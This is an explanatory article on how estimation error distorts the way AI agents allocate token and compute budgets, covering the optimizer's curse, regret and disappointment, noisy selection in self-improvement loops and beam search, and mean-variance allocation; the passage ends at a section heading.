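# Estimation error when AI agents allocate a budget or compute

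## What does it mean for an agent to allocate a budget on estimated values?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in several steps, such as reasoning, calling tools, checking the results and trying again. Each step adds to the cost, which is commonly measured in tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. Providers bill by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. An agent with a fixed budget has to decide how to use its tokens before it knows what results they will produce.

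In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) consider five language-model agents that handle a job one after another and share 12,000 output tokens. The job succeeds only if all five do acceptable work. Each agent's chance of doing so is proportional to 1 − e^(−βL), where L is the number of tokens it gets, so each additional token helps less than the one before. The rate β runs from 0.0005 for the agent that improves slowest with more tokens to 0.003 for the one that improves quickest. An equal split would give each agent 2,400 tokens, while the best split under Yang and Zhu's formula gives the slowest about 4,200 and the quickest about 1,260.

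That calculation takes the five rates as known. In practice, an agent would have to estimate them from old runs or by asking a model, and the split that is best for its estimates may not be best for the true rates.

The *true value* of an option (a task, a phase of a job, or another agent) is what the option would actually yield per unit of budget, or at a stated level of spending. The *value estimate* is the number the agent uses in place of the true value. An *allocation rule* turns value estimates and a budget into shares or selections. Examples are "fund the three highest" and the *equal split*, which ignores the estimates and gives every option the same share.

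Estimation error comes as noise or bias. *Noise* averages to zero and shrinks with more data. For example, an agent that has solved seven tasks out of ten may have a true success rate of 55% or 80%, and ninety more tries would narrow that range. *Bias* is systematic error, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models at work in four test environments, replayed each run to the same model turn by turn, and asked how much more budget it would need to finish. In all twenty pairings of model and environment, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. Asking each model again and averaging its forecasts would reduce the noise but not the bias. Since value here means yield per token, an agent that underestimates how many tokens a task needs also overestimates the task's value.

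### Regret and disappointment

Bad estimates can do two different kinds of damage. *Regret* is the true value lost compared with the allocation that correct values would have produced. *Disappointment* is the gap between the estimated and the true value of what the agent chose. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, set out both for experiments in which a firm tries several versions of something and keeps the one with the best average:

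- regret = true value of the best option − true value of the chosen option
- disappointment = estimate for the chosen option − true value of the chosen option

Suppose an agent can fund one of two tasks. Task A is worth 6 but the agent estimates it at 5, and task B is worth 5 but the agent estimates it at 7. The agent picks B, so its regret is 1 (6 − 5) and its disappointment is 2 (7 − 5). If the agent had instead estimated A at 9, it would have correctly picked A. Its regret would be zero, but its disappointment would be 3 (9 − 6).

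Berman and colleagues point out that regret depends only on which option is chosen, not on its estimated value. Correcting the forecasts without changing their order therefore doesn't improve the choice. Disappointment can occur even when the individual estimates are unbiased, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates is enough to produce it on average. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. For three options of identical true value, where no choice can cause regret, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", put the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

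### Uncertain values and variable outcomes

An agent can be uncertain about an option in two ways. *Estimation uncertainty* is how unsure the agent is about the option's true value. *Outcome variance* is how much the option's results scatter even for someone who knows the true value. Machine-learning papers usually call the first "epistemic" uncertainty and the second "aleatoric" uncertainty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates outcome variance with a fair coin, for which no amount of context or training data would yield a better forecast of heads than 50%. As *JUCAL* (2026) describes it, estimation uncertainty would vanish for anyone who knew the underlying distribution exactly, and it should shrink as data come in.

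Randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the success rate can produce the same estimate. Suppose an agent has tried one type of coding task 10,000 times and solved it 5,000 times. It knows the success rate to within about a percentage point, but its next attempt still has a 50% chance of success. Suppose it has never tried a second type, which, as far as it knows, is equally likely to work always or never. Its first attempt also has an estimated 50% chance of success, but that attempt would reveal the true success rate, while another attempt at the familiar type would add almost no information. A rule that uses only the estimated success rate cannot distinguish between the two types.

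More data helps only if it is informative about what is being predicted. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden bit is zero or one with equal probability. All the training examples come from a region where the labels are coin flips independent of the bit, but the prediction concerns another region, where the label equals the bit. A million more examples from the training region leave the uncertainty unchanged, while a single example from the other region removes it. Similarly, an agent's logs of thousands of short tasks may not reduce its uncertainty about long ones.

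### Three forms of the problem

Some options are all or nothing. In Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, the options are M groups of people, such as schools or age brackets, and the budget pays for treating K of them at equal cost. With vᵢ for the true value of option i, the problem is to choose a set S of K options so as to

maximise Σ vᵢ over the options i in S.

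The decision-maker ranks the options by estimated value and takes the top K, but the score depends on their true values. When options differ in cost, this becomes the knapsack problem: maximise Σ vᵢzᵢ subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B, where cᵢ is the cost of option i, B is the budget, and zᵢ is 1 if option i is funded and 0 otherwise.

Computing budgets more often divide smoothly. An option can take a little or a lot, and each further token buys less than the one before. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, study a language-model controller that splits a sum of money among four phases of a programming job (planning, decomposing, implementing and refining). With xᵢ for the money that phase i receives and fᵢ for the quality it delivers in return, the controller has to

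maximise Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B.

The curves have the form fᵢ(x) = aᵢ(1 − e^(−bᵢx)), where aᵢ is the limit on what phase i can contribute and bᵢ is how quickly its contribution approaches that limit as spending x grows. If the last cent spent on planning added less quality than the last cent spent on refining, moving a cent from planning to refining would raise the total. At the best split no such move can help, so every funded phase has the same marginal return, and a phase whose first cent would add less than that gets nothing. A program can find this split by choosing a trial value for the common return, adding up the spending it implies across phases, and adjusting the value until the sum matches the budget.

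*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats *test-time compute*, the computation a trained model uses while answering, as the same kind of problem. The options are n questions, and the spending on each is the number of answers the model samples for it. The goal is to get the highest average score within a total budget, without knowing in advance which questions are hard.

Investors have a further concern, which is how far the result may swing. Their standard objective, the *mean-variance rule*, is to

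maximise Σ wᵢμᵢ − (γ/2) ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ subject to Σ wᵢ = 1.

Here wᵢ is option i's share of the budget, μᵢ is its expected value, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the results of options i and j (when i = j, this is the variance of option i's result). The number γ sets how much expected value the investor would give up for a steadier result. An agent that uses this rule needs estimates of the covariances as well as the values. A later section derives the solution, which can change sharply with errors in either.

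All three formulas treat the split as a single decision, but many agents allocate their budget as they go. In *PORA* (2026), a controller chooses a short or long reasoning allowance before each action, and every allowance comes out of one budget for the whole episode. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) has two such budgets, one for tool calls and one for tokens, and divides them among competing lines of reasoning. The agent still compares the value of using a token here with the value of using it elsewhere, including at steps it has not reached yet.

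### A worked case with diminishing returns

The effect of errors on a smooth split is easier to see with a simpler curve. Suppose task i yields vᵢ√xᵢ when it receives a share xᵢ of the budget, so its marginal return is vᵢ/(2√xᵢ). The best split makes this marginal return equal across tasks, which means √xᵢ is proportional to vᵢ and the shares are proportional to vᵢ².

If two tasks each have a true value of 1, the right split is 50/50, which yields √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414. Suppose the agent instead estimates their values as 1.5 and 0.5, so one estimate is too high by 0.5 and the other too low by 0.5. It divides the budget in proportion to the squared estimates, 2.25 and 0.25, which gives a 90/10 split. It expects a total of 1.581 but gets √0.9 + √0.1 = 1.265, 10.6% less than the equal split yields. The agent loses value even though its errors average to zero, because squaring turns a 3-to-1 ratio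 in the estimates into a 9-to-1 ratio in the shares.

| Estimates (true values 1, 1) | Split | Total expected | Total received | Regret | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 50/50 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 60/40 | 1.421 | 1.407 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 90/10 | 1.581 | 1.265 | 0.149 | 0.316 |
| 2.0 and 2.0 | 50/50 | 2.828 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |

Small errors reduce the total only slightly here. When the estimates are off by e in opposite directions, the agent keeps a fraction 1/√(1 + e²) of the best total, so an error of 0.1 loses about half a percent, and an error five times as large loses about twenty times as much. In the bottom row, which shows pure bias, the agent doubles every value and still makes exactly the right split, but it gets only half the total it predicted. Overestimation worsens the split of a fixed budget only when it is uneven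 across the options, although even uniform overestimation can cause other mistakes, such as funding a job that isn't worth the money.

The equal split does better in this example because the true values are equal. If they had been 1.5 and 0.5, an agent with correct estimates would have earned 1.581, compared with 1.414 from the equal split, so ignoring the estimates would have reduced the return by the same 10.6%.

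### Where the estimates come from

The most direct source of estimates is a record of past success. *Knapsack RL* (2025) divides practice attempts among the problems on which a language model trains, using success rates from the previous pass through the data as estimates for the current one. Its formula assigns zero value to any problem with an observed success rate of zero, so a problem that the model failed a few times by bad luck would get no more attempts, and the estimate would never be corrected. The method therefore sets aside a fallback allocation for such problems.

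A learned scorer replaces the record with a trained network. In *RCR-Router* (2025), a small network takes in an agent's role, the stage of the job and recent token use, and picks a budget of 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Its errors are harder to inspect because it produces no explicit value estimate, so what it has learned about value shows only in the budgets it favours.

Estimates may also come from a judge model, which reads a finished answer and accepts or rejects it. Wrong acceptances matter most when an agent stops working on a question as soon as the judge accepts an answer. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) calculates the false-acceptance rate at which clever allocation becomes no better than giving each question its attempts in turn.

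The agent can also make its own forecasts. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's controller estimates how many tokens each phase would need to reach about half of its potential quality and how many to reach about 90%. It also guesses the phase's maximum quality, and the program fits the curve to these estimates. Such forecasts need no history, but they cost money. When the budget was half of what the job would cost without a limit, forecasting took about 29% of the system's total spending.

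### Prior and posterior mean

An agent that has seen one success in one attempt could estimate a success rate of 100%, but hardly anyone would believe it. The estimate lacks a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible true value is before any results on this particular task. The results then make the values that fit them more plausible and the others less so. The *posterior mean* is the average of the possible true values, weighted by their updated plausibility.

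*Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), which also distributes practice attempts among training tasks, estimates success rates in a common way. It starts every task with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and adds the real counts. After s successes and f failures, the posterior mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). One success in one attempt gives 67%, and 18 successes in 20 attempts give 86%. The raw rates, 100% and 90%, would rank the two tasks in the opposite order. The method also carries over at most 20 successes and 40 failures per task from old records, so that a long history doesn't overwhelm new results.

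A single estimate, even a sensible one, is not always enough. Suppose an agent can make five attempts at a task it knows nothing about, and needs only one success. If it uses the posterior mean success rate of 50%, it calculates the chance of at least one success as 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Averaged over all the success rates the task might have, the chance is only 83%, because some of those rates are so low that retrying barely helps.

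The prior can also draw on earlier data. In *Give Up to Get More*, the gain over taking the questions in turn comes from records of how a different model had done on the same questions.

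## Why do the options an agent picks turn out worse than estimated?

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates leads to disappointment on average. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate is favourable, so picking the highest selects for favourable errors as well as good options. This is why three equally good options can produce the average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations given earlier, even though each estimate is right on average.

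Suppose an agent chooses between two options that both have a true value of zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely combinations. In three of them, at least one estimate is high, so the agent picks an option it expects to be worth 1. In the fourth, both are low and it expects −1. The agent therefore expects 0.5 on average, although it always gets zero.

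Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. The estimate for C is at least as high as the estimate for B, or the agent would not have picked C. The true value of C is at most the true value of B. Therefore

estimate of C − true value of C ≥ estimate of B − true value of B.

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimate of B is unbiased and B is the same option whatever the errors turn out to be. So the disappointment, which is the left-hand side, can't be negative on average. The errors don't have to be normal or independent. The proof also works for a smooth split of a budget if the total return is a weighted sum of the values, where C is the split with the highest estimated return and B is the split with the highest true return.

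### More options, more noise

When options have equal true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives 1.74 for fifteen. Each further option adds less than the one before.

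The amount by which an agent overestimates the option it picks grows in direct proportion to the noise in its estimates. Suppose an agent compares ten ways of doing a task that each succeed half the time, and tries each one 16 times. Each measured success rate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so the best-looking method will appear about 19 points better than it is. With 256 tries each, the overestimate falls to about 5 points.

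An agent that funds several options overestimates them by less on average than if it funds only the top one, because the lower-ranked picks needed less upward error to be chosen. If four options are equally good, the estimates for the top two are too high by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for the top one alone.

Errors that the options share do less harm. If a judge model overrates every candidate by the same amount, the error does not change which one the agent picks. In the two-option example, perfectly correlated errors would make both estimates high half the time and both low the other half, so the average disappointment would be zero. Negatively correlated errors would make the average disappointment larger than independent errors do.

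### Options that really differ

Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, because the choice then depends only on estimation error. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 1. An error in their simulation made the published disappointment figures too low. In 2007 they corrected the figure for Δ = 1, for example, from 0.22 to 0.54.

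| Gap between neighbouring true values (Δ) | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The regret column follows from an identity in Berman and colleagues: disappointment minus regret equals the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option. The uncorrected 2006 figures happen to match this difference, so subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the regret.

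As the gap between the options widens, disappointment falls steadily, but regret rises and then falls. Regret is zero when all three options are equal, because no choice is worse than another. It peaks at a gap of a little under one standard deviation. When the options are far apart, a wrong choice loses a lot of value, but wrong choices are rare, so regret is lower.

### Telling selection from bias

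An agent's funded tasks could usually fall short of their estimates even if its forecasts are not too optimistic on average, because it selects the tasks with the highest estimates. In an example from Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, every estimate is too high by 0.5 on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With a single option, the average shortfall is 0.5, all of it due to the bias. With ten equally good options, the average shortfall is 2.04, of which selection accounts for 1.54, or about 75%.

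Vilkkumaa and Liesiö then estimated the two shares for 5,610 real decisions about transport infrastructure, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. The chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated, and under their model only about 24% of that came from bias. That percentage depends on the model's assumptions, because nobody learns what the rejected projects would have cost. An agent's logs likewise don't show how the options it rejected would have turned out. They also show that an ordinary regression on the chosen options alone tends to overstate the bias, so an agent that calibrates its forecasts only on tasks it funded may correct for more bias than its forecasts have.

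### When the choice is still right

An agent can be disappointed even when it has made the best choice its estimates allow. Suppose it has the same prior for every option, and all its estimates are equally noisy. A Bayesian correction would then move every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the prior mean. If that mean is 4 and the fraction is one half, an estimate of 8 becomes 6 and an estimate of 6 becomes 5. The option with the highest estimate therefore also has the highest posterior mean, and no other way of choosing from these estimates would do better on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman likewise argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decisions are sound and the error is in the forecast of their results.

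The agent will still pick the wrong option some of the time because of the noise, as the table shows.

Berman and colleagues compared the usual corrections in simulated experiments with different numbers of versions and different effect sizes. Whenever the versions really differed, choosing by the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret. When the differences were small, cross-fitting gave the least biased prediction of how well the chosen version would do. Cross-fitting picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, so it has less data for each step. An agent that needs both a choice and a forecast can make the choice using all its data and correct only the forecast.

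### When the forecast feeds another decision

An inflated estimate causes regret when the agent compares it with something outside the ranking, such as a price. Suppose each of ten tasks is worth 1.0, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, and funding any task costs 1.5. The highest estimate will average 1.77, so the agent will usually pay 1.5 for something worth 1.0. All ten tasks are equally good, so the agent's mistake is funding any of them, not choosing the wrong one.

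Language-model systems that improve themselves make this kind of comparison repeatedly. Such a system proposes a change to its own instructions or code, tests it on a small set of tasks, and keeps it if it scores better than the current version. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a case of the optimizer's curse, because the agent selects changes by a noisy score while its users care about the true score.

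Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large the effect is. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on the selection set. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 separate items. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

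The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the current version. Accepting any rewrite with a positive measured gain is therefore risky, even when there is only one candidate. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5 points, it will still pass about 16% of the time, and when it passes it will appear to raise accuracy by 2.6 points on average.

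The inflated score of an accepted version then becomes the score that the next one must beat. A version that got lucky could therefore keep out better ones that had ordinary luck, which Hu and Tang call "lock-in". Their data are consistent with this but don't establish how much harm it does. With 16 items, the measured gains of versions that replaced an already selected one were too high by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh test items. Drawing new test items each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the average overstatement, though individual readings were still off by about 6 points.

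### Noisier options win too often

The ranking itself goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment under Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the reader's draw, these nine labels ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the label (the disappointment) and 5 fewer than the first box holds (the regret).

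A single such box would have a label above 50 only about 26% of the time. With nine of them, at least one label exceeds 50 in about 94% of draws, so a chooser who picks the highest label almost always gets the wrong box. The errors are still unbiased, but the chooser wrongly treats a label of 60 with an error of up to 19 as if it were as reliable as the exact label of 50. An agent makes the same mistake if it compares one method it has used hundreds of times with nine it has tried once or twice, and picks the one with the best success rate.

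Searches over a continuous range also tend to favor noisy options. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, a post with a simulation, models a searcher who samples points along a curve and keeps the highest reading. When one region is noisier than the rest, the results of 1,000 runs split into two groups, and in one of them the searcher ends up far from the true maximum. Unlucky readings from the noisy region don't offset the lucky ones, because the searcher keeps only the highest reading.

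Different priors have a similar effect. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success for a routine bug fix and 85% for a kind of task that nearly always fails. If both estimates come from equally small samples, the second is more likely to be a fluke, and the agent should probably choose the bug fix.

When an agent doesn't know how noisy each estimate is and has to infer it from the result, an extreme score may be a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the best results don't necessarily come from the most able performers. A score of 90 may be better evidence of quality than a score of 99 if only an erratic method could produce the 99.

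Ranking options by their estimates alone leads an agent to pick uncertain options too often. Rules that penalise uncertainty can make it pick them too rarely, which a later section covers.

### Does a wider search make reasoning worse?

Beam search spends test-time compute on several lines of reasoning at once. With a beam width of k, the system keeps k partial solutions, has the model write k possible next steps for each, scores all k² candidates and keeps the best k. A wider beam uses more compute and gives the system more candidates to choose from, which should strengthen the optimizer's curse. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that beyond some width this makes the answers worse.

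Their model has n candidates, of which one is correct and n − 1 are wrong. The correct candidate is better than the others by Δ, and each score is the candidate's quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about

σ√(2 log(n − 1)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The correct candidate gets no such bonus because there is only one of it. Dalal and colleagues reason that search helps as long as the bonus is smaller than Δ, which gives a largest useful pool of

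n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

If the correct candidate is better by one standard deviation of the noise, the limit is 2.6 candidates. If it is better by 2.33 standard deviations, the limit is 16, which corresponds to a beam width of 4. The square-root formula is accurate only for large pools. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33σ, while the exact average is 1.74σ. Hu and Tang note that for four candidates it gives 1.67σ instead of the correct 1.03σ.

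Dalal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with beam widths from 1 to 4. They used two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, so it needs no extra training. The other was a separate model trained to judge whether each reasoning step is correct.

| Model | Accuracy with perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Accuracy with trained step scorer, width 1 → 4 |
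|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% (+0.1 points) | 71.7% → 75.1% (+3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% (−5.4) | 59.2% → 65.4% (+6.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% (−3.9) | 42.3% → 51.2% (+8.9) |

Dalal and colleagues interpret this as evidence for their formula. They argue that perplexity is so noisy that no width above 1 helps, while the trained scorer is accurate enough to support a width of at least 4. The scorers clearly differ, but the formula doesn't explain the losses.

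The formula shows whether the best wrong score is likely to beat the correct candidate's score. Whether search hurts depends on how it compares with what the system would otherwise do, which is to take a single candidate without scoring it. Suppose Δ equals σ. With two candidates, the correct one scores higher 76% of the time, while a random draw finds it 50% of the time. With 16 candidates, far beyond the supposed limit of 2.6, the correct one has the top score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random draw. Adding wrong candidates lowers both rates, but the scorer still does better than chance.

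The same holds if the model draws every candidate afresh, each with the same chance of being correct. With equal, independent normal noise, a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. A larger pool raises the top score, so it also raises the chance that the top candidate is correct. In a single selection step, the worst case is that the scores are pure noise. Picking the highest is then the same as picking at random, which wastes the extra computation but is as accurate as taking one sample.

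If the losses under perplexity are real, they must have another cause, most likely bias in the scorer. Scoring by perplexity favors predictable text, so a fluent wrong step may score higher than an awkward correct one, and a wider beam is more likely to contain a fluent wrong step. Wrong answers could also have more variable scores than correct ones, and would then be picked too often for the same reason as the nine boxes.

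Dalal and colleagues examined 25 biology questions that Mistral got right with a single sample and wrong at width 4. The wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score. A biased scorer could produce this result, but the winner of a large pool would usually outscore a single unselected sample even if the scorer were unbiased. They also found that the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections, and in one case the correct path's score was worse by only 0.009. These near-ties suggest that selection was often close to random, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. A more direct test of bias would check, across many candidates, whether incorrect ones score higher on average than correct ones at the same step.

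The losses may also be due to chance. The drop for Llama is about 1.5 times the combined standard error of the two accuracies, and the drop for Mistral is about 1.2 times. All three models gain with the trained scorer, each by about twice the combined standard error.

Researchers had already observed both effects. According to Dalal and colleagues, Thrun and Schwartz described the upward bias in 1993 for Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of its actions by trial and error. It updates each value using the highest estimate among the next available actions, so overestimates carry into later estimates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that when an imperfect learned scorer is used to choose the best of many answers, adding more answers improves the true quality of the chosen one at first and then reduces it. Equal, independent normal noise in the scores could not cause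 that decline either, because the expected quality of the top-scoring answer would keep rising with the number of answers.

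## What does estimation error do to mean-variance allocation?

An agent that picks a single winner only needs its estimates to be in the right order. The mean-variance rule penalizes variance, so its allocation also depends on how far apart the estimates are and on the estimated covariances. Harry Markowitz published the rule in 1952 for investors, and most of the evidence on how estimation error affects it comes from stocks.

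### The solution

Suppose the agent may leave part of its budget unspent, and let μᵢ be what a unit spent on option i is expected to yield beyond what the unit would be worth unspent. Giving option i slightly more raises expected value at the rate μᵢ and raises the variance penalty at the rate γ Σⱼ σᵢⱼwⱼ. At the best allocation the two rates are equal for every option. In matrix form this is μ = γΣw, so

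w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ.

Here w is the list of amounts, μ is the list of values, and Σ without an index is the table of variances and covariances. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, undoes multiplication by Σ. The number γ, which measures dislike of variance, changes the total spent but not the proportions.

Tasks are correlated if they tend to fail for the same reason, such as an outage of a tool that both need. If two tasks each succeed half the time and their correlation is 0.9, they succeed or fail together 95% of the time. For two options with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

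w₁ = (μ₁ − ρμ₂) / (γ(1 − ρ²)),

and the same for w₂ with the labels swapped. The subtraction removes the part of option 1's value that the agent could get through option 2. Without correlation, each option simply gets its value divided by γ times its variance.

An agent that must spend its whole budget subtracts the same constant from every value before applying the formula, choosing the constant so that the shares add up to one. A common shortcut, used for the shares below, is to divide each unconstrained amount by their sum.

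### How a small error moves the split

Two options with variance 1, correlation 0.9 and estimated values of 1.0 each get equal shares. If the first estimate rises to 1.1, the numerators become 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a ratio of 20 to 1, so the split is about 95/5. Uncorrelated options with the same estimates would get 52/48. If the first estimate rises to 1.12, the second option's share turns negative. An investor can hold a negative share by selling borrowed stock (selling short).

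The split is so sensitive because the options are close substitutes. Moving budget from one to the other barely changes the risk, so even a small difference in value seems worth exploiting. The formula divides the part that the two options' values share by 1 + ρ, or 1.9, and the difference between them by 1 − ρ, or 0.1. An error in the difference therefore has 19 times the effect of an equally large error in the shared part.

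*Geometric insights into robust portfolio construction* (Dalmeyer and Gebbie, 2021) bounds the angle between the list of amounts and the list of estimated values, using the ratio of the largest to the smallest of these divisors. With two options, the angle can reach 64 degrees at a correlation of 0.9 and 82 degrees at 0.99. At 90 degrees, the allocation would have no overall alignment with the estimates.

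Richard Michaud called mean-variance optimisation an "error maximiser" in 1989, as Dalmeyer and Gebbie recount. It allocates the most to options with high estimated values, low estimated variances and low estimated correlations with the other options. Any of these estimates can look favourable because of error, so the optimizer's curse affects variances and correlations as well as values.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give a more extreme example. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, mean-variance allocation puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. The investor then expects a return of 14.4% but gets 8% on average, with a standard deviation of 26% instead of 20%.

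A large shift in the split doesn't always do much damage, though. If both options in the 95/5 example are really worth 1.0, the uneven split has the same expected value as the equal one, and its standard deviation is only 2% higher.

### What noise costs on average

The average loss has a simple formula when the agent knows the covariances and has to estimate only the values. Suppose it has observed one result from each of N options in each of T rounds, and uses each option's average result as its estimate of that option's value. The vector of estimation errors, e, has covariance matrix Σ/T and shifts the allocation by (1/γ)Σ⁻¹e.

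Let "utility" stand for expected value minus the variance penalty. Utility is a quadratic function of the allocation with its peak at the correct one, so the loss depends on the square of the shift:

loss = (1/2γ) e′Σ⁻¹e,

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ in this way is equivalent to converting the errors into N uncorrelated ones, each with variance 1/T, and adding up their squares. The sum averages N/T. With θ² = μ′Σ⁻¹μ, the best possible utility is θ²/(2γ), and an agent working from estimates gets on average

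θ²/(2γ) − N/(2γT).

*Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005) derives the same expression for normally distributed returns. Here θ is the highest Sharpe ratio (expected excess value divided by standard deviation) that any mix of the options can reach.

The term N/(2γT) is the agent's regret, measured in utility. Its disappointment, the gap between the utility it forecasts and the utility it gets, is twice as large. On average, the forecast is N/(2γT) above the optimal utility, and the utility it gets is the same amount below.

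The rule does better than leaving the budget unspent only if T exceeds N/θ². For ten assets with a monthly θ of 0.2, that is 250 months. Kan and Zhou find that it takes 296 months when the investor also has to estimate the covariances and doesn't correct the estimates. An agent's tasks may have a much higher average value relative to their variability. Ten uncorrelated tasks, each with an average value of half its standard deviation, need more than four rounds. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, they need more than 22 rounds, because correlation reduces diversification and so lowers θ.

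Once the agent knows the covariances, the average loss doesn't depend on the correlations. This is consistent with the 95/5 example because correlated options also have correlated errors when they are observed in the same rounds. A round that overstates one option usually overstates the other, so the agent measures the difference between them precisely.

This protection disappears if the estimates come from separate runs or forecasts. With two options, a correlation of 0.9 and independent errors of variance 1/T, the average loss is more than five times as large. An agent dividing a budget between similar tasks should therefore compare them under the same conditions where it can.

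The loss from estimation error varies widely between samples. With ten options and normal errors, it exceeds 1.8 times the average in one sample out of twenty. Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan study this variation and find that combinations of portfolios balance average utility against its volatility better than any single portfolio does.

### Errors in values and errors in covariances

According to Kan and Zhou, Chopra and Ziemba found in 1993 that errors in the estimated means cause much larger losses than errors in the covariances, and many later studies treated the covariances as known. Kan and Zhou's own formulas show that this simplification is only sometimes justified. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the best possible utility. A loss above 100% leaves the investor worse off than not investing.

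| Options | Months of data | θ | Estimated means only | Estimated covariances only | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 0.2 | 104% | 6% | 127% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.2 | 417% | 43% | 847% |
| 10 | 240 | 0.4 | 26% | 6% | 36% |
| 25 | 60 | 0.4 | 260% | 337% | 1,900% |

The combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses because errors in the covariances magnify errors in the means. Errors in the covariances also make the investor take positions that are too large, by 25% on average with ten assets and 60 months of data.

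Errors in the means reduce utility by a fixed amount, however good the options are, while errors in the covariances reduce it by a fixed percentage of the best possible utility. Errors in the means matter most in finance because θ is small there. θ is larger for ten uncorrelated tasks that each succeed half the time, when unspent budget is worth nothing. Each task's expected value equals its standard deviation, so θ² is 10. After 60 rounds, errors in the means would reduce utility by about 2% of the best possible, and errors in the covariances by 43%. The formulas assume normally distributed results, so these figures are rough for tasks that either pass or fail, but they show that Chopra and Ziemba's ranking can reverse.

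An error in the estimated correlation can also make an otherwise harmless concentration harmful. If the agent estimates a correlation of 0.9 between two equally good tasks that are actually independent, its 95/5 split has 82% more variance than an equal split.

When the number of options is close to the number of observations, the agent underestimates risk as well as overestimating value. In *Performance analysis and optimal selection of large mean-variance portfolios under estimation risk*, Rubio, Mestre and Palomar (2011) calculate the size of both errors, in risk and return, for estimated portfolios in this situation, including those built on corrected estimates.

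### The comparison with an equal split

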